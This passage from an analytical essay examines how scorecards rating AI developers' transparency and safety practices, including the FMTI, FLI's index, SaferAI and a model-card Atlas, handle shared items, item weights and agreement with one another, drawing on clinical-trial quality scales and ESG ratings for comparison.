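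Those percentages are invented, but anyone could calculate the real ones. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* includes every company's score on every item, and the team has also published its 2025 reports. Wan and colleagues compare companies' answers across the editions, but they give examples rather than an average for the nine items.

The average on the shared items would be an unreliable guide in any case. A common rule of thumb in educational testing is that at least a fifth of the questions should be shared and that these should represent the whole exam. Only 9% of the FMTI's items are shared, and they can hardly represent a checklist that covers topics from web crawling to whistleblower protection. One changed mark moves a single company's result by 11 percentage points. If 16 of the 81 marks across all nine companies changed, each as likely to go up as down, the average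 would typically move by about 5 points by chance. A fall of 6 points on the shared items would therefore be weak evidence of a general decline.

The calculation also assumes that scorers apply unchanged items the same way from year to year. In 2025, the team gave companies examples of good answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of those examples. IBM's score could have risen partly because the company knew better what the scorers wanted.

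Individual answers are better evidence. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company disclosed the same information for its 2025 model. Meta had given the type and number of chips it used, but later gave only the type and the total hours of use. In these cases, the public has lost information about a company's current flagship model, and a rule change can't explain the loss. These cases don't show how common such losses were, because Wan and colleagues chose them as examples of regression.

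A score can also stay the same when a company's disclosure becomes less precise. For 2024, AI21 Labs reported using 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. For 2025, it reported "about 1,500 processors" of three types, with a rough split between Nvidia and Google. According to Wan and colleagues, the less precise answer did not change the score. Partial credit might have reflected the difference, but only if the rule rewarded precision.

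The cleanest way to separate the effect of new rules from a change in disclosure would be to score the same documents under both the old and new items in the year of the change. For the nine repeat companies, this would have meant 819 more decisions on the 91 items that the team dropped or altered, on top of the 1,300 it made anyway. But the companies had written their 2025 reports in response to the new items, so they might have left out things they would readily have disclosed if asked. The team could have avoided this problem with less work by keeping about 20 of the old questions in the questionnaire for one more year, without counting them in the published score.

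## What happens when the weights change

Once a team has settled the rules for its items, it must also decide how much each item counts towards the total. In 1999 the epidemiologist Peter Jüni and colleagues showed how much the design of a total can matter, using scales medical researchers had devised to score the quality of clinical trials.

### Twenty-five scales and one set of trials

Jüni and colleagues used 25 different scales to score 17 trials that compared a newer, low-molecular-weight form of the blood thinner heparin with the standard form for preventing clots after surgery. For each scale, they pooled the results of the high-quality and low-quality trials separately.

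| Number of scales | Result in high-quality trials | Result in low-quality trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Almost no advantage for the newer form | Clear advantage |
| 7 | Clear advantage | No clear advantage |
| 12 | About the same as in low-quality trials | About the same as in high-quality trials |

A reviewer who trusted only the high-quality trials could have concluded that the newer form reduces the risk of clots by 10% or by 37%, depending on the scale. The confidence interval for the 10% figure included zero benefit.

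The scales differed in their items as well as their weights, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from weights alone. Assendelft, Koes and colleagues, who had developed one of the scales, objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* (2000) that it was unfair of Jüni's team to test the 1991 version, which they had since revised. Newer versions might have agreed better, but reviewers had no good way to tell which of the 25 scales to trust.

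Jüni and colleagues also examined three components of quality separately. Trials in which the people assessing the outcome knew which drug a patient had received exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average (confidence interval 1% to 57%). This result only just reached significance, and it was one of three tests on 17 trials. The total scores had no significant association with the results, and neither did the other two components, which were how the investigators handled withdrawals and whether they concealed the next patient's treatment from the staff enrolling patients.

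Single components have not reliably predicted trial results in other studies either. Hemilä points to a larger analysis, *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002), which found no association between the results of 276 trials and either double blinding or concealment. The evidence against total scores is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular component, though separate components at least let a reader see what a trial did badly.

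### Cochrane abandons the total

Many of Cochrane's review groups, which each cover an area of medicine, once used numerical scores. In May 2005, 16 statisticians, epidemiologists and review authors met for three days to design a replacement. Higgins (2011) reports that their first principle was "Do not use quality scales". They objected that scales mix how well a trial was reported with how well it was conducted, and give items weights that are hard to justify.

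When Cochrane published the new tool in February 2008, most of its groups had already moved towards judging separate components. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* (2008) found that 41 of 50 groups recommended this approach, while nine recommended a scale. All 41 told reviewers to check whether the investigators had concealed the next patient's treatment, but only two of the nine did. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, note that the popular Jadad scale doesn't cover concealment. A trial could get full marks on the scale even if a doctor could see which treatment was next and steer sicker patients away from it.

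With the 2008 tool, a reviewer described what the investigators did in each area and then judged whether the trial was free of that kind of bias, answering "yes", "no" or "unclear". A later revision changed the answers to low, high or unclear risk. The tool took longer to complete than older methods. Of 187 review authors whom Cochrane surveyed, 44% needed more than 20 minutes per trial, though 83% found the time acceptable.

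The current version, RoB 2, does give an overall verdict. According to Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, a result gets the worst rating it received in any area, unless the reviewers justify an exception. Unlike a sum, this rule doesn't let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. That makes sense for bias, because one serious flaw can ruin a result, but less sense for disclosure, since a model card that omits energy use can still be informative about jailbreaks. If the FMTI team judged companies by their worst domain, Midjourney and Mistral would both score zero because of the upstream domain, whatever they disclosed elsewhere.

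Dropping the total score also didn't make reviewers agree. Cochrane got rid of the arbitrary weights, but the underlying judgements were still difficult, and the four people who tested RoB 2 for Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues agreed only slightly on the overall verdict.

### What guideline authors say about totals

CONSORT and similar guidelines were meant to help researchers write papers, and their authors have been wary of others turning them into scores. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, write that the list "is not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument", but they invite readers and editors to use it to appraise how well a paper reports a trial. Their warning therefore applies to judging a trial's quality by how many items its paper meets, but still allows counting the items to measure how complete the report is.

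Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, object to the counting too. Two papers can have the same adherence but omit different things. Researchers also set their own thresholds, so a paper that meets 75% of the items would count as well reported in a study that requires 70% and badly reported in one that requires 80%. Logullo and colleagues would prefer each guideline's developers to publish a separate scoring form, as TRIPOD's have done. The paper discloses that Gary Collins, one of its four authors, is involved in TRIPOD.

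Researchers keep producing totals anyway, partly because they are convenient. In *Quality of Reporting of Randomized Clinical Trials in Tai Chi Interventions*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2011) judged the items too unequal to add up and declined to calculate a total for each trial. They later reported that the average number of items met had risen from 16.7 in 1992–1996 to 22.0 in 2002–2007. In *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, Puljak (2019) conceded that the equal weights in her team's adherence score were potentially unfair, and recommended publishing the result for each item beside the total.

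Others ignore the warnings. *Safety and efficacy of umbilical cord-derived stem cell therapy*, a review of treatments for cerebral palsy, classes a study as high quality if its paper meets at least 27 of 37 CONSORT items, so a badly run trial would pass if it were thoroughly reported.

### Nominal and effective weight

The weight that a scorecard's designers assign to an item is its nominal weight. Its effective weight is how much it contributes to the differences between companies' totals. One way to calculate the effective weight of item $i$ is

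$$e_i = \frac{w_i \,\text{cov}(x_i, S)}{\text{var}(S)}, \qquad S = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the nominal weight, $x_i$ is the company's mark and $S$ is its total. The effective weights of all the items add up to 1.

If every company fails an item, or every company meets it, $x_i$ never varies and the item's effective weight is zero, so changing its assigned weight can't change the ranking. In 2025, no company received the FMTI's point for disclosing how much its training data overlap with its tests. If that item had been worth 20 points instead of one, IBM's score would have fallen from 95% to 80% and Midjourney's from 14% to 12%, but the ranking would have stayed the same.

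An item has the most influence when about half the companies meet it. If items are uncorrelated and have equal nominal weights, an item that six of 13 companies meet has 3.5 times the effective weight of an item that only one meets. So even an index with equal weights gives its items unequal influence, and its designers can't know each item's influence until they have the marks.

An item that everyone fails is still worth keeping, because it lowers every company's score and lets regulators see what the whole industry withholds. Its effective weight would also rise as soon as one company met it.

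Weighting every item equally is also a choice, because a subject's influence then depends on how many items the designers divide it into. The FMTI has 12 items on how companies acquire data, which together make up 12% of the score. If the team merged them into one item, the subject would make up about 1%.

Li and colleagues did the reverse when they split the 22 items of the 2001 CONSORT list into 40, so that each would cover a single piece of information. The split was sensible because it made each question easier to answer, but it also changed the weights. Two items on randomisation became five, and their share of the total number of items rose from 9% to 12.5%. The item on the trial's objectives stayed whole, and its share fell from 4.5% to 2.5%.

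### The weights in the Atlas

Mamirov and colleagues say the Atlas prioritizes safety-critical disclosures over technical specifications. Their weights can be compared with two simpler schemes, one that weights all 36 items equally and one that weights all eight sections equally.

| Section | Items | Atlas weight | Equal items | Equal sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 9 | 15% | 25% | 12.5% |
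| Inputs and outputs | 3 | 6% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Model data | 3 | 15% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 3 | 5% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Intended use | 3 | 10% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Critical risk | 5 | 20% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Safety evaluation | 9 | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Risk mitigations | 1 | 4% | 2.8% | 12.5% |

Safety evaluation has the largest weight of any section, at 25%, but only because it has so many items. It would have the same weight if every item counted equally. The item with the most weight in the Atlas is the description of the training dataset, at 7%. Descriptions of the model's architecture and of jailbreaks have equal weight.

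Suppose one developer publishes a card that omits critical risk, safety evaluation and risk mitigations but is otherwise complete, and another publishes a card that covers those three sections fully and omits the rest.

| Scheme | Card without the three safety sections | Card with only those sections |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas weights | 51 | 49 |
| Equal items | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| Equal sections | 62.5 | 37.5 |

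The Atlas weights narrow the gap a lot, but the card with no information on safety still scores higher. It would score lower if the three sections were worth 51% instead of 49%. Mamirov and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weights, and it would be hard to justify 49% over 51%. The paper also gives a count of 23 subsections, while the table has 36. Using 23 would change only the scheme with equal items, because the other two depend on the sections.

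Mamirov and colleagues also say that their weights reveal gaps that unweighted scoring hides, but they don't publish unweighted scores for comparison. They identify the largest gaps by adding up the points that all 50 models lost on each item. Deception comes first with 148 points lost, followed by hallucinations with 124 and child safety with 116. Each is worth 4%, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on it. Twenty of the 36 items, including sycophancy, privacy risks and the results of red teaming (attacks by testers), are worth 2% or less. Even if no developer had disclosed anything about one of these items, the models would have lost at most 100 points on it, too few to put it in the top three. The ranking therefore partly reflects the researchers' own priorities. The share of models that lack each disclosure would be a better guide to what developers omit.

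### When weights hardly matter

People may also worry too much about weights. In 1976 the statistician Howard Wainer argued that predictions usually lose little accuracy when all predictors get equal weight instead of the statistically best weights. His argument applies when the predictors are on the same scale and a higher value on each one predicts a higher outcome.

In one of several examples the psychologist Robyn Dawes gave in 1979, judges predicted graduate students' first-year grades from ten facts about each student. The average judge's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the actual grades, while adding up the ten facts with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Weights estimated from one sample of students and applied to another did slightly worse than equal weights, at 0.57, because they had partly fitted chance patterns in the first sample.

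The same logic applies to two totals made from the same marks. Suppose that $k$ items vary equally and every pair has a correlation of $r$. If one total uses weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and the other uses equal weights, the correlation between the totals is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{r + (1-r)/k}{r + (1-r)\sum w_i^2}}$$

As $r$ rises, the numerator and denominator both get closer to 1, and the weights matter less. For the Atlas weights, $\sum w_i^2$ is about 0.037. The table gives the correlation of the Atlas total with a total that weights all items equally and, by a similar calculation, with one that weights all sections equally.

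| Average correlation between items | With equal items | With equal sections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Even a weak correlation between items makes the three schemes broadly agree. But if scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.98 between two schemes still leaves shifts of roughly 4 points, which could reorder companies as close together as those in the middle of the FMTI.

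The argument fails when companies that do well on some items do badly on others, as with the two imaginary cards. Real cards show hints of this. Mamirov and colleagues compared five leading models' cards and found that Meta's card for Llama 4 emphasised its environmental footprint and how to fine-tune it, while xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack. Such developers would easily change places in the ranking if the weights changed. The argument also fails if some items are negatively correlated with what the checklist is meant to measure, as in the example based on Greenland and O'Rourke's criticism, where developers with weaker tests met more of the easy items.

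Dawes and Wainer were also concerned with predicting an outcome, such as grades, that researchers can later compare with the predictions to see which weights were most accurate. A disclosure score has no such outcome, so nobody can use this method to show that one set of weights is better than another.

### Trying other weights

When nobody can justify one set of weights, the designers of an index can try many and see how the results change. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommend this in their 2008 handbook on composite indicators. The designers first list the choices they could reasonably have made differently, such as the weights, the items to include and the method of combining them. They then recalculate the ranking for many combinations of these choices and publish the range of ranks for each country or company. They can also work out which choice causes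 most of the variation, which is sensitivity analysis in the strict sense.

For example, four model cards might have these scores in three sections:

| Card | Technical details | Intended use | Safety | Average | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 1–3 |
| Q | 50 | 65 | 70 | 62 | 1–2 |
| R | 40 | 50 | 80 | 57 | 1–3 |
| S | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 4 |

In the last column, each section can have any weight from 20% to 60%. Q ranks first with equal weights, P ranks first if technical details count for 60%, and R ranks first if safety does. Q never falls below second place, while S is always last because it scores lowest in every section. The averages alone put P just behind Q and don't show how differently their ranks depend on the weights.

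Some real comparisons are as secure as S's last place. In the 2025 FMTI, Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35. Anthropic met 13 items that OpenAI missed, and missed only two that OpenAI met. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those two items counted, on average, more than 6.5 times as much as the 13. No plausible weights would do that, so Anthropic's lead on this checklist doesn't depend on counting all items equally.

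Weighting the FMTI's three domains equally would also make little difference, because they have similar numbers of items. Anthropic earned three of the 34 upstream points and 43 of the other 66. Its score would move from 46 to somewhere between 44 and 48, depending on how those 43 points are divided between the model and downstream domains. But its score would be 9% for a reader who counts only the upstream items and 65% for one who ignores them.

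SaferAI's scorecard uses expert weights for its 65 items, which cover four dimensions of risk management. Stelling and colleagues calculate what a company would score if it matched the best mark that any company earned on each item. This hypothetical company scores 75% on governance, 54% on risk treatment, 47% on identifying risks and 39% on analysing them. The average of these four scores is 54%, the same as the company's overall score, so the dimensions probably count about equally. Giving one dimension 40% of the weight and the others 20% each would put the overall score between 51% and 58%, depending on which dimension got the extra weight.

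Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is less secure. Anthropic scored 75% on the item for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while three other companies scored 25% and the median was zero. If this item has an average weight, it adds about 1.2 points to Anthropic's total and apparently nothing to OpenAI's. Without it, the two companies would be roughly level.

FLI's reviewers choose their own weights, so they can adapt them to each model, which a fixed scheme doesn't allow. For example, they can give protection against tampering more weight when anyone can download the model and less when the developer keeps it on its own servers. But the reviewers don't mark the items separately, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores with different weights. Outsiders can do this for the Atlas if they have its labels, and for the FMTI using its published marks.

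### Profiles instead of totals

A scorecard can also avoid weights by publishing a profile, which presents several results side by side without adding them up. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues apply this idea to the results of AI tests. Their system collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests, and attaches four separate signals:

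| Signal | What a reader learns | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether basic settings needed to repeat the test are public | 96.5% of results lack at least one |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is filled in | The median benchmark has 10.7% |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the result | Only one party reported 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs |
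| Comparability | Whether results from different setups or reporters diverge | In 94 of 181 groups with several reporters, scores differed by more than 5% |

The system reports a profile instead of letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings. A profile can show that a result is easy to reproduce even though nobody has explained what the benchmark measures, which a total could hide. Policymakers and researchers also get different views of the same record. If a setting is missing, policymakers see a plain statement that the way the model was prompted is not documented, while researchers see the name of the missing setting.

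Reuel and colleagues still rely partly on totals, because their completeness signal is a number from 0 to 1, with fractions for partly filled fields. It therefore has the same problems as any other disclosure score, on a smaller scale. The fields for preregistration and for whether a benchmark is still maintained are empty for every benchmark, so they lower every completeness score without helping to tell benchmarks apart.

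The median of 10.7%, about three fields out of 28, may be low partly because the system hadn't collected the documentation for many benchmarks. Much of the information comes from automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, and the system had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635.

With a profile, readers have to weigh the signals themselves, and they may do it badly. As Mao argued about quality scores, people who don't see explicit weights will apply hidden ones. A regulator comparing two companies has to decide whether better reproducibility makes up for less independent testing, and can't tell from the four signals alone. But the regulator can choose weights to suit the decision, which the designers of a single total can't do in advance for every reader.

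## Whether different scorecards agree about the same companies

Two scorecards that measure the same property should rank the same companies in about the same order. Checking whether they do is the test of convergent validity. Their scores can differ because one checklist may be harder, so a rank correlation is a fairer test than the gap between scores. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

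### Six ratings of the same companies

Fund managers have had this problem for longer with the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings they use to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99, but those agencies all estimate one well-defined quantity, the chance that a borrower will default.

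Berg and colleagues then worked out where the disagreement came from. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water or lobbying, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave each category. This let them split the difference between two agencies' ratings of a company into three parts. With one category that both agencies cover and one that only each agency covers, the split is

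$$R_A - R_B = \underbrace{v_A D_A - v_B D_B}_{\text{scope}} + \underbrace{w^*(C_A - C_B)}_{\text{measurement}} + \underbrace{(w_A - w^*)C_A - (w_B - w^*)C_B}_{\text{weight}}$$

where $C$ is an agency's mark in the shared category and $w$ its weight there, $D$ and $v$ are the mark and weight in the agency's own category, and $w^*$ is a common weight applied to both.

For example, scorecard A might give a company 80 for safety tests (weight 0.6) and 50 for governance (weight 0.4), for a total of 68. Scorecard B might give the same company 60 for safety tests (weight 0.5) and 20 for training data (weight 0.5), for a total of 40. If the two safety-test weights are averaged to 0.55, scope accounts for 10 points of the 28-point gap, measurement for 11 and weight for 7.

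In the ESG ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. One agency might measure labour practices by staff turnover, for example, and another by the number of lawsuits. The agencies' marks didn't always match closely even on facts in public records, such as whether one person is both chief executive and chair.

The split between scope and measurement depends partly on how broad the categories are. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no matches and counted all the disagreement as scope. They repeated the analysis with an existing set of 26 categories from an accounting standards body and got consistent results.

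They also found a halo effect. An agency that gave a company a good mark in one category tended to give it good marks in the others. This tendency explained 15% of the variation in category marks, after allowing for the company and the category.

### xAI at the bottom and near the top

In December 2025, xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the FMTI, tied with Midjourney for last place. The same month, Mamirov and colleagues' Atlas gave xAI about 80%, which put it among the best providers, with Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. The Atlas may be easier to score well on, but that wouldn't explain why it grouped xAI with Anthropic and Meta, which scored 32 and 17 points higher than xAI on the FMTI.

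Different weights don't explain it either. Wan and colleagues publish each company's FMTI marks by subject, and the table applies the Atlas weights to the marks on roughly matching subjects.

| Atlas sections | Weight | Closest FMTI subjects | xAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model details, inputs and outputs | 21% | Model information | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Model data | 15% | Data acquisition and properties | 0% | 29% | 18% |
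| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Compute | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Intended use | 10% | Acceptable use policy | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Critical risk, safety evaluation | 45% | Risks | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | Model mitigations | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| **Total with Atlas weights** | | | **7** | **34** | **48** |
| **Published FMTI score** | | | **14** | **31** | **46** |

The matching is crude, but the new weights barely move Meta and Anthropic, and they push xAI further from 80%.

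A better explanation is that the two teams assessed different models. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the later Grok 4.1, whose documentation focuses heavily on safety. The FMTI gave xAI no points for risks or model mitigations. A model that scores zero in the Atlas's three safety sections can get at most 51% overall, so a thorough new card could account for up to 49 of the 66 points between xAI's two scores.

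Meta's scores allow a rough check on this, because the FMTI scored Llama 4 and Mamirov and colleagues also list it among the models they evaluated. Meta's two scores still differ by about 49 points. If everything except the choice of model affected Meta and xAI equally, the newer Grok would explain only the other 17 points of xAI's gap. But the Atlas reports an average for each provider, so Meta's 80% may include models other than Llama 4.

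Differences in sources probably matter less. For xAI, both teams relied on public documents. Meta wrote its own FMTI report, so the FMTI's scorers had more information than the Atlas's, yet Meta scored far lower on the FMTI than on the Atlas. The Atlas may have credited companies with information from outsiders' web pages, but that seems unlikely to have added 49 points.

The remaining possible explanations are the items and the scorers. To reach 80%, Meta must have earned at least 29 of the Atlas's 49 points for safety, but it earned one of the FMTI's ten points for risks and model mitigations. Stanford University (2025) notes that Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4, which makes the high Atlas score more surprising. Meta seems to have received very different scores on much the same subject, which Berg and colleagues would call a difference in measurement.

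Some of the FMTI's rules are stricter than the Atlas's. It requires published code and prompts, and it awards one of its points only if the developer names the outsiders it contracted to evaluate risks. The Atlas's language models may also have scored generously, as such models tend to. Disagreements between the FMTI's human scorers matter little here. Even if xAI had an average company's number of disputed points and all of them had been decided against it, reversing those decisions would have raised its score only to about 25.

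The published results can't separate the effect of the items from that of the scorers. Running the Atlas's software on Grok 3 would cost about six cents and isolate the effect of the model. Having people apply the Atlas's items to the excerpts given to its models would cost more, but it would show how leniently the models scored compared with people.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI scores Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally, but two other scorecards put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. SaferAI gave Meta's safety framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch, which scores AI companies' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Meta 1.06 grade points and Google DeepMind 1.76. SaferAI ratings released the same month gave Meta 22%, up from 14% the year before, according to MLex's *AI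 companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025).

A one-point lead on SaferAI's scale is practically a tie, so the disagreement is about whether the two companies differ much, and less about which is better. Scope is a plausible cause. SaferAI reads only the framework, while Stelling and colleagues describe both FLI's index and AI Lab Watch as covering many safety practices beyond it. FLI's grades for July 2026 fit this explanation:

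| FLI domain | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | C | C− |
| Governance and accountability | C− | D+ |
| Existential safety | D | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | C | D− |
| Information sharing | B− | D+ |

The two companies' scores are closest on safety frameworks, the only domain SaferAI also scores. A company can write a decent policy but test its models less thoroughly or publish less about them.

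This can't count as independent support for SaferAI's scores, though, because the four indicators in FLI's framework domain are SaferAI's four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. FLI's reviewers decide the grades themselves, but they assess the same things. The Atlas isn't fully independent of the FMTI either, since Mamirov and colleagues used an earlier edition of the FMTI as a reference when choosing their items.

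SaferAI's scores are also out of date for several companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also reports that all of them except xAI have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models come close to a danger threshold. These changes could raise or lower a company's SaferAI score.

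### The FMTI and FLI's index

Eight companies appear in both the 2025 FMTI and FLI's summer 2026 index, if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. Spearman's rank correlation takes the difference $d$ between each company's two ranks:

| Company | FMTI score | FMTI rank | FLI score | FLI rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
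| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so for $n = 8$ companies

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.79$$

This is higher than the correlation between any two ESG agencies' ratings, but it is based on only eight companies, compared with 924 for the ESG ratings. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.96.

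Most of the agreement comes from both scorecards putting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the top three. If two scorecards agreed on the top three but ordered those three at random, and the other five at random too, their correlation would still average 0.71. Among the other five companies, the actual correlation is only 0.2. For example, the two scorecards rank DeepSeek and Meta in opposite order, so a buyer choosing between them would get a different answer depending on which scorecard they used.

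DeepSeek accounts for half of the total disagreement. It scored 44% on the FMTI's items about computing power, behind only IBM and Writer, and 75% on basic information about the model, but nothing on monitoring after release. FLI asks mainly about safety work and governance, and DeepSeek has no published safety framework, so its gap in rank seems to reflect a difference in scope. Yet leaving out the FMTI's technical items makes the two scorecards agree less. Ranking the companies only by its 17 items on risks, model mitigations and monitoring after release lowers the correlation to 0.66. With so few companies, reducing one disagreement can easily create another. DeepSeek drops to sixth, closer to its rank with FLI, but Mistral rises to fourth, while FLI puts it last.

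FLI also grades a domain called information sharing, which should be closest to what the FMTI measures. When companies with tied grades are given their average rank, the FMTI's rank correlation is 0.75 with information sharing and 0.91 with current harms, which covers subjects such as safety benchmarks, user privacy and military use. If the FMTI specifically measured transparency, it should correlate more strongly with information sharing than with current harms. The difference may well be due to chance, and information sharing also includes things like support for regulation. But a halo effect, in which reviewers who think well of a company grade it generously on everything, would also produce this pattern.

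The different dates complicate the comparison, because the FMTI scored companies' flagship models as of May 2025 and FLI collected evidence until June 2026. FLI's previous edition came out in the same month as the FMTI, and Fortune (2025) reports its ranking as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For the seven companies that the FMTI also scored, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.71. Comparing editions published in the same month therefore doesn't improve the agreement, mainly because FLI then ranked xAI fourth.

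By July 2026, xAI had fallen to seventh in FLI's index and Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. For the eight companies in both that edition and the previous one, the two FLI rankings have a correlation of 0.79, the same as FLI's correlation with the FMTI. The FMTI's rankings have changed even more. Among the six companies in all three of its editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025, and the correlation between those two years' rankings is −0.66. Whether these shifts come from real change or from new items, a gap of a year or two between scorecards can affect how well they agree as much as who made them.

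### Complementary scorecards

Scorecards may disagree because they are meant to measure different things, in which case a reader learns more from several than from one. Mamirov and colleagues call their approach "complementary" to the FMTI because they rely only on what anyone can find online. Stelling and colleagues present theirs as deeper and narrower than FLI's. The difference in aims is a good explanation for the disagreement about Meta and Google DeepMind, since a company's policy and practice can differ, and a regulator would want to know about both.

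The explanation that the scorecards measure different things is less convincing for xAI, because the FMTI and the Atlas both have "transparency" in their names and are both meant to show how much a developer discloses. If they do measure different things, readers can't learn how transparent xAI is from either one unless it specifies the kind of transparency it measures. If they measure the same thing, at least one of the results is badly wrong, unless xAI's documents improved enormously between Grok 3 and Grok 4.1.

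Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that noisy ESG ratings still contain useful information, especially about stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings, because that would fix an imperfect measure in place and let companies manipulate it. Combining several noisy ratings makes sense when they are all meant to measure the same thing and their errors are mostly independent. But an average of an FMTI score and a SaferAI score would mix facts about training data with promises about future risks, and it isn't clear what a high average would mean. Scorecards on different subjects can complement each other, but the more their subjects differ, the less their agreement can confirm that either is right.

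The names matter because readers take them literally. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said that a company gets 100% from SaferAI if it has implemented its safety measures in an exemplary way, but SaferAI had scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, saying that FLI's grades don't certify how safely a model performs and are more useful for comparing how vendors are governed.

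The three scorecards measure different things, which their names don't make clear. The FMTI measures how many of 100 chosen facts a company discloses about itself and one flagship model. SaferAI measures how fully a safety policy covers 65 points of risk management, and FLI's grade is the average opinion of seven experts about a company's safety practices. DeepSeek could therefore publish more than most companies about the computing behind its model and still get an F from FLI's experts.

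## Whether reports match what was actually done

Anyone who scores an AI company's documents has to take much of their content on trust. A developer may leave out a test it ran or describe one too favourably, and outsiders rarely have a second record to compare with the report. Medical researchers sometimes have one, because the investigators in a clinical trial usually write a detailed plan, called a protocol, before they enrol any patients. Other researchers can also ask the investigators afterwards what they did.

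### Papers checked against protocols and authors

Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, examined every finished phase III (late-stage) trial that the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group had run since 1968. The group is a publicly funded network of cancer researchers in the United States and Canada. It had finished 59 such trials and published 56 of them, in 58 papers. Soares and colleagues extracted the same details from the papers and the protocols, and the group's statistical office confirmed what the investigators had actually done.

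The trials' methods were better than the papers suggested. A central office assigned the treatments in all of them, so the staff enrolling patients couldn't know which treatment came next, but only 24 of the 58 papers mentioned this. Soares and colleagues found that investigators had calculated in advance how many patients they needed in 44 trials, but only nine papers reported it. The exception was dropouts, which the papers covered as often as the original files did. A scorer who assumed that unreported methods weren't used would have concluded that 41% of the trials concealed upcoming treatment assignments, when all of them did.

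This network was probably unusual. Its own committees and the National Cancer Institute had to approve its protocols, and Handoll replied in *Quality of randomised controlled trials* (2004) that an established, motivated and informed group is likely to have well-designed trials. Two of the seven authors also worked in the statistical unit that confirmed the data.

Two other studies used less select samples. *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use concealment* (Devereaux and colleagues, 2004) recorded whether 105 trial papers reported concealment and blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment), then obtained answers from the researchers who wrote 98 of them. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols and the published* (2005) went back to the protocols of 102 trials that ethics committees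 in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995.

| Safeguard | Second record | Papers that left it unclear | Of those, trials that used it according to the second record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Radiotherapy network's files | 34 of 58 | 100% |
| Sample size calculation | Radiotherapy network's files | 49 of 58 | 71% |
| Analysing patients in the group first assigned | Radiotherapy network's files | 18 of 58 | 44% |
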